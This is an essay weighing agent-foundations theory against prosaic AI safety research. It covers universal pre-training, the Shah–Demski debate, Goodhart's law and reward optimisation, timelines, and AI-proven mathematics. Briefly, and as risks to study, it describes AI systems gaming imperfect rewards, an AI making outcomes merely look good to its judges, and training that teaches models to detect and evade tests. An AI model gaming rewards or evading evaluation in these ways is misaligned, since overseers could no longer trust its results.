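Training a network on no data from our universe gives a cleaner test of how much mathematics alone can supply. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) trained networks on data made entirely by random computation. He passed random or constant strings of characters through small neural networks with random parameters. The output had some structure, with certain characters and patterns recurring in partly predictable ways. Feeding this output back through new random networks made the structure deeper. He tested the trained networks, which had seen about 20 million examples, on human text that included Wikipedia, a German book and the Linux source code.

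Bloem's networks chose among 256 characters, so random guessing would score 8 bits per character (lower is better). The networks beat that score on every dataset. On the real-world data, they also did substantially better than a Markov model that learns from the same short passage and predicts each character from at most the five before it. Larger networks did better than smaller ones.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the distinction between Schelling and mundane mathematics. The networks had been given no facts about our universe, yet what they had learned helped them predict human writing. Some useful regularities therefore belong to computation in general, as Altair would expect. Bloem gives a modest example of such a regularity: a character that is common at the start of a string will probably be common at the end.

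The networks still learned mostly from observed data. When Bloem took a network trained on 20 million artificial examples and trained it further on Wikipedia or Linux code, it reached roughly the same level as a network trained from scratch, but about a million examples sooner. That comparison doesn't count the artificial examples, which would be worth the extra training only if people reused the network for many tasks. The networks also failed at some very simple patterns. In one, six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse, so a perfect predictor would average only half a bit per character. Bloem admits that a truly universal predictor should have no trouble with this, and that calling his method universal is a slight overstatement.

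Bloem also generated data with a universal Turing machine with limited time and memory, and the results differed from those of the random networks. He suggests that the random networks may have done better partly because they run faster on modern chips, and partly because the patterns they tend to produce happen to suit natural language. The second explanation would be a practical case of the problem of choosing a universal machine. In theory the choice makes a difference of at most a constant, but an engineer with a fixed budget has to find out which choice works best.

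### From prediction to action

A model whose predictions are almost ideal on average could still make a poor agent. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) assumes that a model is close to an ideal universal predictor on average over its training data, and asks how large its errors can be when an agent relies on its predictions. A small average error still allows large errors on rare tasks. If the average excess error is 0.001 bits per training episode, and all of it falls on a kind of task that occurs once in a million episodes, the excess error is 1,000 bits in each of those episodes.

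An agent's own choices can make this worse, because an agent that plans with a faulty model tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates. If people rarely tried those actions while collecting the training data, the rarity of the actions can multiply the rarity of the task. Suwandi proves that for a fixed universal prior, infinitely many computable environments can produce errors of this order. But if the agent's observations have not yet distinguished the rare task from common ones, the model makes the same predictions for all of them, and only the rarity of the actions matters.

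Suwandi also points out that the papers comparing language models to Solomonoff induction do not establish his starting assumption for any predictor that people actually use. AIXI Labs plans to apply its safeguards to agents built from language models, so its researchers would have to show that a language model predicts much as AIXI would on ordinary data, and also estimate how often the agent will enter situations that the data barely covered.

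## What alignment needs from a theory, and how much time there is

Even if mathematicians proved that a canonical theory of rational agents exists, alignment researchers would still have to decide whether to spend years developing it. That decision depends on what they could do with the theory and how soon they would need it. Rohin Shah told Abram Demski that coming to believe in a theory of rationality as good as the theory of evolution would be a significant change of mind for him, but that he still would not rate MIRI's work more highly at the margin.

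### Shah's three doubts

In an exchange under Ngo's essay, Shah wrote that MIRI's researchers seemed unusually confident that they would learn more about ideal agents than people already know, that they could use this knowledge to build AI systems they understand better than today's, and that they would do so in time to affect real systems. Shah agreed that there was more to learn, somewhat agreed that it would help, and did not believe that it would come in time.

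Later work supports the point they agreed on. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to define exactly the failures commonly attributed to AIXI as a model of an agent inside its world, and to prove that they occur. They concentrated on a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to predict. Describing more exactly how an ideal fails is progress, but it does not provide a replacement for the ideal.

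Shah thought their main disagreement was whether such knowledge would help to build AI. Demski still thought that nobody can align an AI with high confidence without understanding it better, but added that this understanding is also a risk because it could speed up AI capabilities.

Demski shared Shah's pessimism about whether a theory would arrive in time. He chose to work on theory anyway, because the alternatives looked worse to him and because he thought his skills would contribute most if a theory did arrive in time. He and Shah therefore chose different work largely because they had different forecasts about prosaic methods, and a proof that a canonical theory exists would not change those forecasts.

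### How exact a theory has to be

Shah doubted that a theory of rational agents would be useful, arguing that only a very precise theory can support several levels built on top of it. He allowed that an imprecise theory is often good enough for building one level. He adapted Demski's comparison with biology, saying that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, however fascinating the question of what makes animals evolutionarily fit.

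Shah weakly believed both that MIRI's theories would always be imprecise and that AGI was at least two levels above them. He counted two levels because the theories would have to change how people do machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe AGI. The argument doesn't count against the informal work on machine learning safety that he favoured, because that work is about existing systems and needs only one level.

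Ben Pace, another participant, objected that biologists had learned from the theory of evolution what kind of process built every part of every organism, and said he would bet that the theory had revolutionised medicine. Shah credited the mathematics of natural selection and the discovery of genes and DNA, which allow precise predictions. He doubted that the general insight would have had much influence without them, or that a better account of what makes particular animals fit had changed anything important.

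A more specific counterexample was the medical advice not to use antibiotics unnecessarily. If one bacterium in ten million happens to resist a drug, an infection of a billion bacteria contains about a hundred resistant ones. A drug that kills all the others leaves those hundred to multiply. Doctors can follow this reasoning without an equation for the fitness of a bacterium. Shah found the example plausible, but thought people would have discovered resistance anyway, though later and after more deaths. He concluded that imprecise theories can still help when people need to get everything right the first time. This is a large concession, because many people in agent foundations believe alignment has to be right the first time.

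Demski also argued that precision is different from usefulness. Astronomy is very precise but has few industrial applications, partly because it deals with such long periods. Medicine is about as messy as the study of fitness, but people use it every day.

Another reply was that engineers can design for errors, as they do in computers that keep working when some of their transistors fail. A chain of 50 independent steps that are each 95% reliable holds only about 8% of the time. If engineers could carry out every step in three independent ways and take the majority result, each step would fail only 0.7% of the time and the whole chain would hold about 70% of the time. With five ways, it would hold about 94% of the time.

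This is a good answer for transistors, which mostly fail separately, but it is less convincing for a theory of agents, where one false assumption could undermine every argument that relies on it. Shah also doubted that a theory of embedded agents would provide error bounds tight enough to use. As far as he knew, theories of why deep learning generalises did not provide such bounds for deep learning's main successes.

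### Goodhart's law and exact concepts

John Wentworth bases his case for theory on what happens when an AI searches very hard for ways to satisfy a goal. *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) starts from what it calls the obvious stupid idea, to have people label behaviour as good or bad and train an AI to do what they label good. People will sometimes label bad things as good, so the AI learns to produce whatever looks good to them. It may also learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere. Wentworth compares this to people using condoms even though evolution selected their ancestors for having children.

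Neither fault is necessarily serious in an AI that resembles its training examples and does nothing extreme. Both become serious under strong optimisation, because a measure stops being a good guide to what people want once somebody makes it the target (Goodhart's law). Wentworth tells the story of a Soviet factory whose managers rewarded it for the number of nails it made and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got lumps of steel.

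Suppose a company trains an AI to write reports, and the company's raters give a report one point per page because long reports look thorough. Suppose the real value of a report with *x* pages is *x* − *x*²/20, since each extra page takes more of the reader's time.

| Pages | Raters' score | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | −15 |

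If the AI writes only short reports during testing, the score seems to be an almost perfect measure, because raising it helps until reports reach ten pages. After that, raising it does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies this pattern in AI systems that learn from rewards, where optimising an imperfect reward beyond some critical point lowers performance on the true objective. The paper also proposes a way to measure the size of the effect.

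Wentworth thinks theorists can escape Goodhart's law by finding what he calls the "True Name" of a concept, a mathematical definition that continues to work under strong optimisation. His example is a secure device that leaks a radio signal. Zero correlation between the leaked signal and the secret one isn't enough to protect the secret. If the secret signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, their correlation is zero, yet anyone who hears the leak knows whether the secret is 0. The designers should instead require zero mutual information between the signals, because then an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the secret from the leak, however clever the analysis.

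A commenter objected that nobody can achieve or even confirm exactly zero mutual information in a physical device. For example, two independent coins that both happen to land heads, heads, tails will look related in that sample. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If the score for a report were always within half a point of its real value, whatever the report's length, picking the report with the highest score would lose at most one point of value, because the score could overrate the chosen report by up to half a point and underrate the best one by up to half a point. The raters' score does badly because it is nearly right for short reports but very wrong for long ones.

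This reply is correct, and it means theorists need a concept that is roughly right everywhere an AI might take it, rather than a perfectly exact one. After another commenter questioned the word "precise", Wentworth changed it to "robust" in the post. Shah's doubts about precision therefore don't directly refute Wentworth, although a definition that has to hold in every situation may be just as hard to find.

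Even a robust definition protects people only from the dangers they have modelled. In the discussion of *Why Agent Foundations?*, one reader pointed out that a device with no radio leak might still leak secrets through vibrations, but thought such definitions help defenders organise their thinking. Defenders can use a proof to see which assumptions to check, and if the device leaks anyway, they know that one of those assumptions is false.

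Prosaic researchers can answer that developers correct systems as they build them. In the example, readers would complain about twelve-page reports, and the company would deduct points for length long before reports reached thirty pages. Wentworth concedes that competition and reputation solved the problem of bad nails before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. He also concedes that people could see the one-time pad was a secure cipher before anyone could prove it. But he points out that people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often with disastrous results.

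People can correct a fault only if they notice it while they can still fix it. Wentworth expects the worst failures to look fine at first, as when an AI designs a world to look wonderful to the people judging it. In his exchange with Demski, Shah accepted that if AI systems become much more powerful in one sudden jump, people can gather less evidence beforehand, and the case for studying only existing systems is weaker. He was not convinced that MIRI's approach would be right even then. Wentworth's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that gains its abilities suddenly than for one that gains them gradually under close supervision.

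Developers could also limit how hard an AI optimises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a principled limit in general-purpose AI. It holds that developers cannot rely on training to give a system the intended goal even if they specify it perfectly, which they usually cannot do. If so, the True Name of human values would not be enough, because developers would still have to get it into the network. Wentworth's plan allows for this by also including a search for exact definitions of goals and optimisers, which people could use to inspect a trained system for unintended goals. A limit on optimisation could be available sooner, but it would make an AI less useful, and a competitor might leave it out.

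### Four ways a theory could help

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four arguments that supporters of MIRI's research have made for it. They found that supporters had sometimes left it unclear which argument they were making. "Highly reliable agent designs" is an older name for much of agent foundations.

| Argument | What researchers would gain | Main objection |
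|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Insight into some ways AI could fail | The same insight may speed up AI |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts for finding and fixing safety problems, with or without an exact theory | Work on machine learning also clears up confusion, and inexact concepts may be too remote from real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one AI that people understand | No such theory exists, or nobody could use it in a practical AI |
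| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do | The same objections, against a more demanding goal |

Wei Dai has argued that decision theory can help people understand how AI might fail, but he gave the risk of speeding up AI as a reason for no longer working on the subject himself.

The deconfusion argument depends least on realism about rationality. Its supporters compare aligning AI today to planning a trip to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. Rice and Manheim's examples of this argument include the 2018 comment by a researcher who was still confused after giving up the idea of a true rationality. They identify the researcher as Demski.

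Precise specification and prediction both require an exact theory, which Rice and Manheim define as one that people can extend through two or more levels. For specification, researchers need to understand only the one advanced AI they build, but for prediction they need to understand every AI, including those that others build by methods nobody understands. Rice and Manheim knew of no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, though some critics seemed to attribute that argument to MIRI. Wentworth does argue for it. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. Statistical mechanics adds nothing to quantum mechanics in principle, but in practice nobody could predict much about a gas without it.

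Rice and Manheim combine the arguments in a logical formula, under which agent foundations should be a top priority if AI safety matters, machine learning research is unlikely to make AI safe, and at least one of the arguments for deconfusion, precise specification or prediction succeeds. Someone who expects prosaic methods to work can therefore accept every theorem and still deny that agent foundations should be a top priority. The deconfusion argument can also justify the research to someone who thinks no exact theory exists.

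The formula overrates prediction because it requires only that people can find an exact theory, whereas for precise specification it also requires that they can use the theory to align AI. Even if developers could use a theory to predict that their AI would deceive them, that would not show them how to build one that wouldn't.

Such a theory could still be useful if it persuaded them to stop. As part of its plan, AIXI Labs hopes to use theory and experiments to convince leading scientists that advanced AI is dangerous, which would strengthen the case for pausing its development. This might require a much less complete theory than building an agent would. In 2016, Christiano similarly wanted to know early whether prosaic AGI could be aligned, because people would need time to coordinate.

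### Short timelines

Each of these plans takes time. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough. Demski left MIRI later that year. Cole Wyeth said in July 2026 that he increasingly expected powerful AI soon, and was moving from curiosity-driven foundational work to more direct safety work. AIXI Labs thinks its safeguards could plausibly succeed only if there is somewhat more time and alignment turns out to be easy.

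*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that short timelines are no reason for theorists to give up. If AI systems start doing alignment research, people will have to tell them what to work on. Even a hopelessly incomplete research programme could serve as a prompt, and without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. The argument applies particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, which human researchers might take decades to make practical, whereas interpretability is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

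One reader, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines still make long-term research perhaps ten times less useful, and that theory takes time away from testing existing systems and from policy. He also warned that a mistaken research programme could mislead future AI researchers, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work will still matter.

Vladimir_Nesov does not claim that theory is as valuable with little time as with a lot, so the two positions are closer than they look. How much they differ in practice depends on how likely AGI is to be near. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing both the probability of each timeline and how much good a given strategy would do under it. Suppose a year of foundational work is worth 10 units if AGI is decades away, and a year of prosaic work is worth 4 in either case. With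 Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten, foundational work is worth only 1 unit if AGI is near, so a researcher should prefer it only if the chance that AGI is near is below two-thirds. If handing the work over to AI raises its value in the near case from 1 unit to 3, the threshold rises to 86%. The numbers are invented, but they show that Vladimir_Nesov's argument could change somebody's choice without making timelines irrelevant.

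Vladimir_Nesov's readers also disagreed about who would decide which research to hand over to AIs. Nikola Jurkovic thought the leaders of AI companies would decide, so theorists should make their programmes credible to them. Wentworth answered that no company keeps the best models to itself for long, so outsiders could use them to pursue theories that the companies ignored. Others objected that the companies might devote most of their computing power to their own research, or stop selling their best models once these became dangerous or profitable enough to keep.

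### When machines do the mathematics

AI systems can now do some of the work that Vladimir_Nesov had in mind. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for about fifty years. The conjecture is that every network that stays connected when any single link is cut has a collection of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. The edges of a cube are an easy case, because the loops around its six faces use each edge exactly twice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model divided the work among 64 subagents and took just under an hour. The mathematician Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations.

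OpenAI then used an unreleased version of its next model, Astra, on problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade. It published solutions to ten of them, with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. As Willison (2026) notes, OpenAI said that each solution had cost less than $2,000, but it did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. The cost per solution could be much higher if any failed attempts are included.

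These two results give some support to each side of the argument about access. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI timed the first proof to coincide with GPT-5.6 Sol's full public release, so outsiders could soon try the model on their own problems. Astra was a research tool that OpenAI could use but nobody outside the company had yet.

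There is also some evidence that human preparation matters, as Vladimir_Nesov's argument requires. One researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol a ten-page prompt for another problem. The model had helped to put the prompt together from closely related work, the researcher's own earlier ideas and OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture. But that researcher started with an exact problem. Anthropic (2026) discusses First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, and repeats its creators' warning that most modern research consists of working out what the question is.

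This is a serious limit for agent foundations, which has few questions as exact as the cycle double cover conjecture. An AI could try to complete the proofs that Eisenstat has only sketched for condensation, because he has already defined the objects involved. Asking one to prove something about what makes an agent corrigible is much harder while people still disagree about what "corrigible" should mean. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition matches the intended concept. Turing, too, found it harder to define a procedure than to write the proof that followed from the definition.

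Automation could speed up prosaic research more than it speeds up theory, and widen the gap between the two, because each prosaic experiment returns a score. An AI can propose a training method, try it on a small model, measure the result and move on to the next, perhaps many times a day.

But Goodhart's law also applies to the score. Suppose an AI tries 1,000 methods that have no effect, and tests each with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 points. The best will typically appear to improve safety by about 6 points. Repeating the test on new questions would expose this luck, but it might not expose a method that had taught models to detect when they are being tested, since they would detect the new test too. To catch such a method, researchers would need either a way to identify a model's goals or a definition of honest behaviour that an AI could not satisfy by cheating. Wentworth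 hopes to get these kinds of things from theory.
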